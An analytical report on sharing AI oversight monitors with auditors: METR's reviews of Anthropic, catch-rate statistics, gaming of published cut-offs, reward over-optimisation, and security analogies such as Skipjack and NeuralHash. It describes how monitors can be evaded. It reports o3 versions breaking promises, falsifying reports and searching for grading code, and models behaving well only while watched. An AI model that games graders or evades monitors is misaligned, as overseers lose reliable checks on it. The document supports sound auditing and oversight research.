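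It helps an auditor to know why a monitor flags a record. Suppose a monitor flags every planted record of data theft, but only because all the planted records mention a file called "secrets". It would get a perfect score on the test and miss most real thefts. An auditor with query access could discover this by renaming the file, but only if they thought to try it. An auditor who could read the monitor's reasoning would probably notice at once.

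But Casper and colleagues argue for what access makes possible, which is a separate question from how much it helps. The later measurements suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first look inside a model. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which lie detectors that read a model's internal activity only weakly outperformed those that did not. Apollo has some interest in the conclusion, because it describes evaluations that look inside models as a core part of its vision.

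### What private material changed in METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most direct evidence about oversight models, because the reviewers saw non-public material and explained, within limits, how it affected their conclusions.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues conducted what they call a relatively lightweight review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their only source was the company's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. GovAI had already found the published figures insufficient for judging the monitoring system, but readers could not have known from those figures whether they overstated or understated how well it worked.

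The reviewers still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. So the private examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but not their overall verdict. If the models had been more capable, the same examples might well have changed the verdict too.

The reviewers learned this from a written account, without querying the monitor or visiting the company. Some of the benefit credited to access may therefore come from a fuller report, which a lab could give auditors without sharing any model.

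Private material has also made METR less worried. For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and concluded that they had no large influence on its views. The reviewers got more from asking questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen, and some of the answers led METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious.

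Anthropic reported that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This answer, which someone who read only the report would not have had, made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

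Questions from outside auditors can also lead a lab to learn something new about its own training. During the 2025 review, METR asked how much pressure training had put on the models' chain of thought. This matters for monitoring because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

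METR also asked for permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good, and an auditor with only published figures could not use it.

The 2025 review also shows why an auditor needs to know what a monitor is for. METR asked for evidence of the monitors' accuracy, and Anthropic supplied some. METR then considered testing the monitors itself with MALT, its collection of examples of agents' behaviour. After talking to Anthropic's researchers, it decided against this because the behaviour in MALT did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect. Without those conversations, METR might have run the test and published a low catch rate that was poor evidence of the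 monitors' accuracy.

Evidence from outside the lab also mattered in two reviews about automated research. METR says it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, supported the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

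None of these reviews was an experiment. No second team reviewed the public version alone, and the reports differed in subject, length and quality. METR also has a stake in showing that access is valuable, since it asks labs for access. Events in March 2026 do allow a rough comparison. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, which relied on reading and asking questions, recommended that someone attack Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents. Two weeks later, METR published a hands-on test of that monitoring, which had found several new weaknesses.

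### Testing a claimed catch rate

An auditor can refute some claims about a monitor with very little access. Suppose a lab says that its monitor catches 95% of serious misconduct. The auditor writes 200 fresh cases, and the monitor catches 160 of them, or 80%. A standard formula gives the plausible range for the true rate:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96, which makes the range include the true rate in about 19 out of 20 tests. With p = 0.8 and n = 200, the range is about 74% to 85%, far below the lab's claimed 95%. If that claim were true, the monitor would be expected to miss about 10 cases, but it missed 40.

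Suppose the auditor has only 20 cases and the monitor catches 18. That is 90%, but the range for the true rate is about 70% to 97%, which includes the lab's claimed 95%. A monitor that really catches 95% would miss two or more of 20 cases about a quarter of the time, so the result is no reason to call the claim false. It is also little reason to believe the claim, because a monitor that really catches only 80% would catch 18 or more about one time in five.

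Small tests therefore often fail to expose an overstated figure. If the true rate is 90%, a test with 200 cases will refute a claim of 95% about four times in five, while a test with 20 cases usually won't. A lab that limits an auditor to a few cases can expect to pass, and can then truthfully announce that an independent test did not contradict its figure.

The test also needs the kind of definite claim that Cotra finds lacking. "95% of serious misconduct" is too vague, because the lab could reply that the auditor's cases were unrealistic or included conduct the monitor was never meant to catch. An auditor can prevent much of this argument by getting the lab to define serious misconduct in writing before the test, with examples, and to say how many cases its own figure is based on.

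Five of the six forms of sharing allow some version of the test, but they differ in what the auditor has to take on trust.

| Form of sharing | Can the auditor test 200 fresh cases? | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | No | The lab's choice of cases and its count |
| Lab runs the auditor's cases | Yes | That the lab used its everyday monitor and returned every verdict |
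| Direct queries | Yes | That the everyday monitor, with its usual settings, is the one answering |
| On-site inspection | Yes, if the lab lets the auditor use the live system | That the lab did not change the system for the visit |
| Weights given to the auditor | Yes, if the instructions and cut-off come with them | That the lab uses the same weights and settings itself |
| Published weights | Yes, on the same condition, and so can anyone else | The same |

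If the auditor only needs the catch rate, the second form is enough, provided the lab is honest and careful. This is a point in favour of keeping the models inside the lab, because the lab can take a real test without giving outsiders access to its monitor. However, the lab sees the cases, so the auditor has to write new ones next time.

Deeper forms of access become useful after the test, because verdicts alone can't show why the monitor missed 40 cases. It may have misinterpreted them, or its instructions may not cover that kind of conduct. On-site inspection can also reveal gaps in coverage that no number of test cases would show.

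### The same audit with and without the monitor

To measure what access to an oversight model adds, researchers would have to run the same audit with and without that access. A lab could copy its review pipeline and plant 20 faults in the copy, such as a group of agents whose records no monitor reads, a cut-off for flagging that is far too high, or a filter that discards real flags. Several teams would then audit the copy with equal time, money and computing power. Half could query the lab's monitor and read its instructions and settings. The others would get a written account of the pipeline and the agents' records, and could use only their own oversight models.

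Because the researchers would know every planted fault, they could count how many each team found and how many false alarms it raised. They could also compare each team's estimate of the catch rate with the true one. The kinds of fault found would matter more than the totals. If both groups found the discarded flags but only the teams with access found the bad cut-off, auditors would know what to ask for. A third group with only query access would show how much of the benefit comes from the settings.

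Auditors differ in skill, so one excellent team could distort the comparison. Each team should therefore audit two copies with different faults, one with access and one without, and half the teams should start with access. The study would still need a willing lab and more experienced teams than probably exist today. Planted faults may also be easier to find than the ones engineers create by accident.

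METR could collect weaker evidence much sooner. In its next review, its staff could read the public report and record an estimate of the monitor's catch rate before opening the private material. They could record a new estimate after reading that material and another after testing the monitor, then publish all three.

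## Whether disclosure makes an oversight model easier to evade

Opponents of sharing oversight models fear that giving auditors access will also make the models easier to evade. Supporters reply that a monitor that depends on secrecy is a poor one. Nobody appears to have compared how often people or agents evade a lab's deployed monitor before and after disclosure, so both sides argue mainly from theory and from experiments with other classifiers.

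### Kerckhoffs's principle

The principle that only a system's key should need to stay secret dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher without causing trouble. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a design can slow attackers, who first have to work out what they are attacking, but object to making secrecy the main protection. They argue that this gives designers false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws and other designers from learning from them.

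Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. They can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A 128-bit key, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, adds that attackers must not be able to extract the secret by querying the system.

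No part of a learned classifier is both quick to replace and hard to guess. Replacing its weights means retraining it, and a new model trained on similar data will probably have many of the same blind spots. Nobody can calculate how hard those blind spots are to guess, and every verdict reveals a little about them. A lab can change the cut-off score in seconds, but a cut-off with two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values.

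*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a classifier whose design is public but which depends on a secret key. The paper does not address an attacker who also has the key. If a similar design worked for monitors, a lab could show outsiders everything except the key. Without such a design, Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for labs to plan for leaks, but a weak reason to publish a monitor that a leak would make less effective.

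### When disclosure helps the defender

Computer scientists say that keeping a system's workings secret does not make it secure, while soldiers say that disclosure helps the enemy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains the disagreement by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
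|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

The hard cases are in the bottom right corner, where a warning that lets defenders repair a fault also reveals it to attackers. *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that the model ranks effects only as high or low, so arithmetic can't settle these cases.

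Whether secrecy helps depends largely on how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Secrecy works well against a first attack on a military base, but badly for a firewall, which hackers can probe thousands of times with little effort. Swire also thinks secrecy can help surveillance, since people behave differently when they know where the listener is.

A safety classifier on a public chatbot is more like the firewall. Users see at once when it blocks them and can try again, although the lab may close their accounts. A monitor that reads agents' records afterwards is closer to surveillance, because the agent usually isn't told the verdict. Secrecy should therefore protect the monitor better than the classifier, unless the lab also uses the monitor's verdicts in training, because training gives the agent's model feedback on a huge number of attempts.

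In Swire's account, disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system, nobody can reach the friendly ones privately, and no chain of command can make them install repairs. These conditions fit small companies that use a public safety classifier but not a lab's internal monitor, because the lab knows who its auditors are and can order its own engineers to fix a fault. Swire's account therefore supports disclosing working monitors to auditors but not to the public. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. Labs have both, and a lab that withholds a monitor to protect a trade secret shouldn't present this as a security measure.

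Evidence from ordinary software suggests that disclosure can change the timing of attacks more than their number. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics analysed 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. They compared flaws announced immediately to the public with flaws first reported privately to the software's maker or to security firms. Attacks on the first group started and ended sooner, but the total number was about the same. Immediate public disclosure did raise the risk of a first attack and the share of targets hit, according to the journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. But attacks on software end partly because companies install patches. A classifier's blind spot may have no quick patch, so publishing it could make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

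### The mathematics of a published rule

Economists and computer scientists have studied how people adapt to rules that judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives each case x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant may then change x into some other case y, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

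f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises Contestant's payoff by 2, so Contestant changes a rejected case only if some change that would get it accepted lowers the payoff by less than 2. Jury wants the verdict on the changed case to match the truth about the original one. Since Jury moves first and can predict the response, it can choose a stricter rule that gives correct verdicts once Contestant has adapted.

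Whether Jury can find a good rule depends on the costs. If the cost of a change is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, as with buying books, Hardt and colleagues have a fast method that gets as close to the best possible result as Jury likes. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a central assumption of computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even locally optimal rules, which no small change would improve, are hard to find. Nobody knows what it costs a misuser to disguise a request or an agent to disguise its conduct, so a lab can't assume that a good rule will be easy to find.

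Hardt and colleagues say secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, though they allow that some classifiers may need secrecy. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the effect of publishing a rule as the designer's loss under a public rule divided by the loss under a secret one. In their model, people can game only the public rule.

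Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, drop that assumption. Their users don't know the rule f, but they see some of its decisions, form a guess f̂ (read "f-hat"), and adapt to the guess. The price of opacity is the difference this makes to the rate of wrong verdicts:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The effect of secrecy on errors is the error rate when users respond to their guess about the rule, minus the rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, publishing the rule would have led to fewer errors, and if it is negative, to more.

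### A cut-off with and without secrecy

Suppose a safety classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at or above a cut-off. Each day it receives 600 harmless requests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 60, and 400 harmful ones, spread evenly from 60 to 100, so there are ten requests per point. Any user can lower a request's score by up to 10 points by rewording it, but users do this only when they think the request would otherwise be blocked and that rewording will get it through.

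If nobody reworded anything, a cut-off of 60 would make no mistakes. Once the lab publishes it, senders reword the 100 harmful requests that score between 60 and 70 so that they score below 60 and get through. A lab that expects this can publish a cut-off of 50 instead. Rewording can't bring any harmful request below 50, so the classifier blocks them all. Harmless requests that score between 50 and 60 still get through, because their senders can reword them all to score below 50 and do so.

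The table compares these published cut-offs with secret ones that users guess wrongly.

| Cut-off | What users believe | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 60, secret | 55 | 50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 60, secret | 65 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 50, published | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 50, secret | 45 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
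| 50, secret | 55 | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |

In the last row, harmless users with scores from 50 to 55 think they are safe and change nothing, while those with scores from 55 to 60 reword just enough to get under 55. The classifier blocks both groups. In the row above, users with scores from 55 to 60 think they can't get under the threshold, so they don't try.

Secrecy therefore helps a lab that has ignored gaming but hurts one that has prepared for it. Ghalme and colleagues prove a general version of the second result. Whenever a user's wrong guess about the secret rule changes the verdict, the lab rejects a user it would have accepted had the rule been published. This helps the lab if the user is a misuser and hurts it if the user is honest.

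The effect can be large even when users guess well. In a simulation with one score per person, the price of opacity started near 0.5 and settled at about 0.3, even though users' guesses were almost exactly right by then. With data on 20,222 loan applications, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions and still about 4 when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts suffered most, because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

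In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight found that disclosure made models easier to game, but that good design prevented most of the damage. They gave 1,557 Kenyans a phone app and offered some of them money if, for example, it classed them as high earners from how they used their phones. When participants learned the rule, the predictions of standard models got 23% worse on average, while those of a model built to anticipate manipulation got only about 8% worse.

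These results carry over to oversight models only if harmless users adapt too. If a chatbot blocks a chemistry student's question, the student may well reword it, and would benefit from knowing the rule. A harmless coding agent probably won't change its behavior to look less suspicious, and nobody should want it to learn how. If harmless users never adapt, a published cut-off of 50 blocks the same 100 harmless requests as a secret one, and the advantage of publishing disappears. The argument against secrecy is therefore much stronger for public-facing safety classifiers than for monitors of internal agents.

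### Human misusers

A misuser who loses nothing by rewording a request doesn't need to know the cut-off. In the example, misusers who always lower the score by the full 10 points get the same harmful requests past a cut-off of 60 whether it is secret or published. How far they can lower the score matters more, and a classifier's instructions or weights might teach them to lower it further. If they could lower it by 20 points instead of 10, the lab would need a cut-off of 40 to stop them, which would put 200 harmless requests at risk instead of 100.

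Monitors of internal agents have fewer human misusers to detect, but an attacker who had taken over one of those agents could evade its monitor more easily if they knew how it worked.

### Developers who train against a shared grader

A developer who trains a model against a grader can evade the grader without meaning to. Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake, so the model may get worse by other measures even as its score rises. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

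Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Human judgements were expensive, so a large "gold" grader played the part of the humans. Its verdicts trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small grader and watched what happened to its gold score. When they did this by generating n answers and keeping the one that the small grader liked best, the gold score followed

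R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from where they started, and α and β depend on the grader. The gold score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. At d = α/β it is back where it began, although the small grader's own score has kept rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with βd replaced by β log d. With larger graders and more training data, the gold score began to fall later. Graders of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

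More data helps slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the grader and K, which corresponds to d², is how far the developer lets the model move. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold grader. Combining several graders, or marking down answers about which a grader is unsure, can reduce the problem, but neither removes it.

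Suppose one lab gives its grader to a second lab, which trains a model against it. If an auditor later uses the same grader on that model, the score will be too high, and the auditor may not be able to tell by how much. This can happen even if the second lab acts in good faith. A licence could ban training against the grader, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. The auditor would be safer keeping a different grader that no developer has trained against.

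Withholding graders would keep the auditor's measurements reliable, but it wouldn't improve the model or stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate grader.

### The watched model

Safety researchers worry most about evasion by the model under oversight. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that a model can change its behaviour because of what it has read about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and it counts monitors as graders.

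A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on this information, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

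The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
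|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The pattern also held for harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions more often chose the grader's preferred style over one preferred by users, leadership or an invented EU law, while their choices among those other three changed much less. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheats on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

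This doesn't show that a published monitor would corrupt the next generation of models. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short tasks, and they had to adjust their method a lot before it worked reliably. Each copy of the model was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents on the chosen theme, whereas a few technical reports would make up a far smaller share of a model's training data. The documents also described what the grader rewards but not what it misses.

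Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss the worry about published text. It also suggests that some publication could help, since the late version mostly kept its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty. Swire also lists deterrence as a possible benefit of disclosure. But the model may behave well only while it expects to be checked, so a lab should be more cautious about disclosing where its monitor doesn't run than about disclosing what the monitor looks for.

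A model could learn about the monitor even if the lab kept it from the public. In up to a third of runs on certain tests, some versions of o3 searched for the code that would grade them, and training also teaches a model what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may only correct the model's beliefs about the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers this outcome most likely in a model that pleases its overseers now in order to achieve something else later, and suggests that today's models mostly seek approval for its own sake. When the model itself is the evader, a lab's decision to train against its monitor may matter more than a decision to show the monitor to an auditor.

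### Which form of sharing reaches which evader

| Form of sharing | Human misusers | Another developer's training | The watched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Little help | No | Could read how closely the lab watches |
| Lab runs the auditor's cases | Only through a leak | No | Only through a published report |
| Direct queries | Only through a leak | If a developer trains on the verdicts | Only through a published report |
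| On-site inspection | Only through a leak | Only if know-how reaches a rival | Only through a published report |
| Weights given to one recipient | Only through a leak or theft | If the recipient is a developer | Only if details become public |
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, through what people write about them |

When a lab shares its oversight model with a vetted auditor, the risk comes almost entirely from leaks and careless reports, and no evaluator is known to have leaked an oversight model. Sharing with another lab adds the problem of over-optimisation, even if both labs keep the model secret. Publication exposes the model to all three evaders and can't be reversed.

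### What a lab could repair

After a leak, a lab could retrain its monitor. But Björkegren and colleagues are sceptical of the common practice of keeping a rule secret and updating it periodically. In their simulations this sometimes worked badly, and the rule and people's attempts to game it didn't always stabilise. Retraining also needs examples of the monitor's mistakes. A lab may never learn which misconduct its monitor missed, whereas a lender eventually learns who failed to repay.

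Moving a secret cut-off takes less work and helps for a while against evaders who aim just below the line. It doesn't stop those who have learned to lower their scores by a lot, and it may wrongly flag more honest users, as in the example. A lab that shows an auditor the model and its instructions could still leave the current cut-off out of the published report, since readers need only the catch rate and false alarm rate it produces.

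Using several different monitors is more promising. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes keeping one classifier hidden to detect evasion of the visible one. Choosing at random between known classifiers offers less protection, because attackers can still learn about them by probing. Suppose an evader has learned to pass a published monitor every time, and a hidden monitor normally catches 80% of misconduct. If the two monitors' blind spots were unrelated, the hidden one would still catch 80%. Since AI models tend to make the same mistakes, 50% might be more realistic, but the published monitor would catch none. A sudden rise in cases that only the hidden monitor flags would also warn the lab that someone had learned to evade the published one.

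An auditor's own monitor could serve as the hidden one, as long as the lab never trains its models on the verdicts.

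## What cryptography, antivirus software and bank stress tests show

Nobody has compared evasion of an AI lab's monitor before and after the monitor was disclosed, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields that have had to decide whether outsiders could see a security tool. Four useful cases are a classified cipher, antivirus software, programs that recognise images of child abuse, and the models American regulators use to test banks.

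### Skipjack

In April 1993, the US government announced a plan to give the public strong encryption that police could still unlock with legal authority. Devices would use Skipjack, a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. Because the public couldn't check whether the cipher was secure, the government invited 11 outside experts to examine it. They would need security clearances and could publish their findings but not the cipher's workings, and six of them declined.

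The five who accepted saw a great deal. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the designer gave them a complete account of the cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how its staff had tried to break it. The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, and did their own work in between. Denning ran tests at the NSA, whose staff helped with the programming, and Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers that protect classified information. The five reviewers published their report 37 days after the first meeting.

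The reviewers had too little time for a full evaluation of Skipjack. Dozens of people at the NSA had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. The reviewers couldn't repeat this, so they mainly checked how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and ran several tests of their own. They therefore depended quite heavily on the agency they were checking. One of them, Maher, was also working on an AT&T telephone that used the encryption chip. The report discloses this, but the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on independence would probably exclude someone in that position today.

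The reviewers' first conclusion was about brute force, which means trying every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, and those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, had 56, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

which takes us to 2029. Anyone who doubted the assumption about costs could change it and redo the sum. They also found no significant risk of a shortcut that would be faster than brute force.

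Their third conclusion was that Skipjack satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, because its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. The government had other reasons for secrecy. Someone who knew the design could build compatible devices that the police could not unlock, and could learn techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified data. A lab should likewise be able to tell an auditor whether a leak would weaken its monitor or only help competitors.

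The report covered little besides the Skipjack cipher. The reviewers had looked at other parts of the system, including the chips, the storage of the keys and the mechanism that gave police access, but they left these for a final report because some were still being designed. The final report seems never to have come out. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a weakness in the police-access mechanism. A casual reader of "experts find Skipjack sound" could easily have thought the reviewers had vouched for that mechanism, though they had not. Readers could make the same mistake about an audit that examined a monitor's weights but ignored the review pipeline.

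The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reports that five Israeli researchers sent out their first observations the next day, after several hours of work. Over the following months, outsiders broke slightly altered versions of the cipher and found an attack faster than brute force on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but they did not break the full cipher.

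The five reviewers were right, which shows that a small group under a promise of secrecy can give the public a correct answer. But public analysis revealed how narrow the cipher's security margin was. The reviewers can hardly be faulted for missing the attack on 31 rounds, since it used a technique that researchers published only after the cipher became public. This also favours openness, because people who study a design for their own reasons may bring methods that no panel had thought of.

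Skipjack was easier to review than a monitor would be because its design was the same in 1993 and 1998, whereas a lab may change its monitor's instructions the week after an audit. Skipjack also had a key, which a monitor lacks.

### Antivirus software

Antivirus companies share more with their competitors than AI labs do. Some license their engine, the part of the product that decides whether a file is malicious, to other companies. G Data, for example, has built products around an engine from Bitdefender. Antivirus companies also exchange samples of malicious files, because any company's customers may be the first to encounter a new threat.

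Much of this exchange goes through VirusTotal, a website that a Spanish company started in 2004 and Google bought in 2012. Anyone can upload a file and see which of about 70 scanners flag it. VirusTotal also gives security companies access to the uploaded files, so a company can find out why its scanner missed a malicious one. The scanners' makers supply working copies without publishing the source code. This is equivalent to letting everyone query an oversight model directly.

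By 2016, some newer security companies were paying VirusTotal for other companies' verdicts without offering a scanner of their own. That May, VirusTotal began requiring companies that received antivirus results through its paid service to add their own scanners to the public site. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews from testers who followed good practice. CrowdStrike, one of the newer companies, added a scanner in August.

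AI labs could share monitors under a similar rule. A lab that wanted other labs' verdicts on a set of test records would have to let them query its own monitor, so no lab could benefit without contributing. The rule would work less well with three or four labs than with 70 antivirus companies, because a single refusal would remove a large part of the benefit to the others.

Sharing verdicts can lead scanners to copy one another's mistakes, as Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, demonstrated in 2010. It made 20 harmless files, deliberately marked ten of them as malicious in its own scanner, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the files that Kaspersky had marked. Someone who saw 15 scanners agree would have thought the evidence overwhelming, although 14 of them had copied Kaspersky's verdict. AI models already tend to make the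 same mistakes without copying one another's verdicts. If labs began training their monitors on each other's verdicts, agreement between the monitors would give an auditor little evidence that they were right.

Criminals can query scanners as well. VirusTotal shares uploads with antivirus companies, so testing new malware there is risky. Some criminals turned instead to private services that ran the same scanners but reported nothing to those companies. An American jury convicted an operator of one such service, Scan4You, in 2018. Antivirus companies could not have prevented criminals from testing malware by keeping their scanners off VirusTotal, because anyone can buy an antivirus program and test files against it.

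Antivirus software has stayed useful anyway, mainly because its makers can repair it quickly. They receive new malicious files from customers worldwide and update their products many times a day. Infected customers complain, and their computers hold the evidence. An AI lab can change its monitor just as fast, but it has far fewer known misses to learn from.

Antivirus makers and testers also had to agree on how outsiders should test the products, and in 2008 they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its principles are that tests should be unbiased, reasonably open about their methods and statistically valid. Under its 2018 protocol, a tester publishes a plan beforehand, notifies the companies whose products it will test and lets them comment on the results. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the procedure, but it doesn't certify that the results are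 correct.

A dispute between CrowdStrike and the testing company NSS Labs shows why both sides wanted rules. In 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its product, and the judge refused. In a settlement two years later, NSS Labs withdrew the result and accepted that it had not configured the product properly. An auditor could make the same error by testing a monitor with the wrong instructions or cut-off, which is a good reason to let the lab check the settings before the test.

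NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several antivirus makers, alleging that they had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the standard, but later dropped the case. Companies that help write the rules for testing their own products will always face this suspicion, whether or not it is justified, and so would a standards body run by AI labs.

VirusTotal warns people not to use its site to rank antivirus products, because the scanners it runs may behave differently from the versions customers buy. Even in an industry with decades of sharing, outsiders can't assume that the tool they can query is the same one customers use.

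### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Online services find known images of child abuse by reducing each picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that stays almost the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. The service compares this code with a list of codes for known images, which child protection organisations maintain, so it can search for illegal pictures without holding a collection of them.

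Microsoft developed the best-known of these programs, PhotoDNA, with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It licenses PhotoDNA for free to organisations it has vetted, such as online platforms, police forces and child protection charities, and has not published the method. This resembles a lab lending its oversight model to other labs and to auditors who promise to keep it confidential.

The arrangement has worked for a long time, though the secret leaked. By 2021, outsiders had a compiled copy of the program, and a researcher showed that the codes it produces reveal more about the original pictures than Microsoft had suggested. Services kept using PhotoDNA. Much of its value lies in catching people who share old images without taking precautions, and a leak does little to change their behaviour.

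Apple took a different approach with NeuralHash, a neural network announced in August 2021 that would run on customers' devices and check photos being uploaded to the company's cloud storage. Apple published a technical description and supportive assessments by outside academics, but not the network itself.

A version was already on people's devices, inside the operating system, and within two weeks of the announcement a developer had extracted it and posted instructions for others to do the same. Outsiders soon showed that two unrelated pictures could have the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version, that a second, secret program on its servers would check every match, and that no person would look at an account until it had about 30 matches.

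Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. A threshold can make the chance that small. If a customer has 10,000 photos and a program wrongly matches one photo in a million, the customer can expect 0.01 false matches, and reaching a threshold of 30 by chance is practically impossible. But the calculation only works if false matches happen accidentally and independently. Someone who can produce them on purpose isn't limited by those odds, so after the extraction the second program had to provide much of the protection that the threshold had seemed to provide. Error rates for an AI monitor also describe accidental errors better than ones caused deliberately.

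Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The extraction embarrassed the company but probably wasn't the main reason for these decisions. Privacy groups had objected from the start that a government could order Apple to search for other kinds of pictures, and that objection didn't depend on anyone extracting the network.

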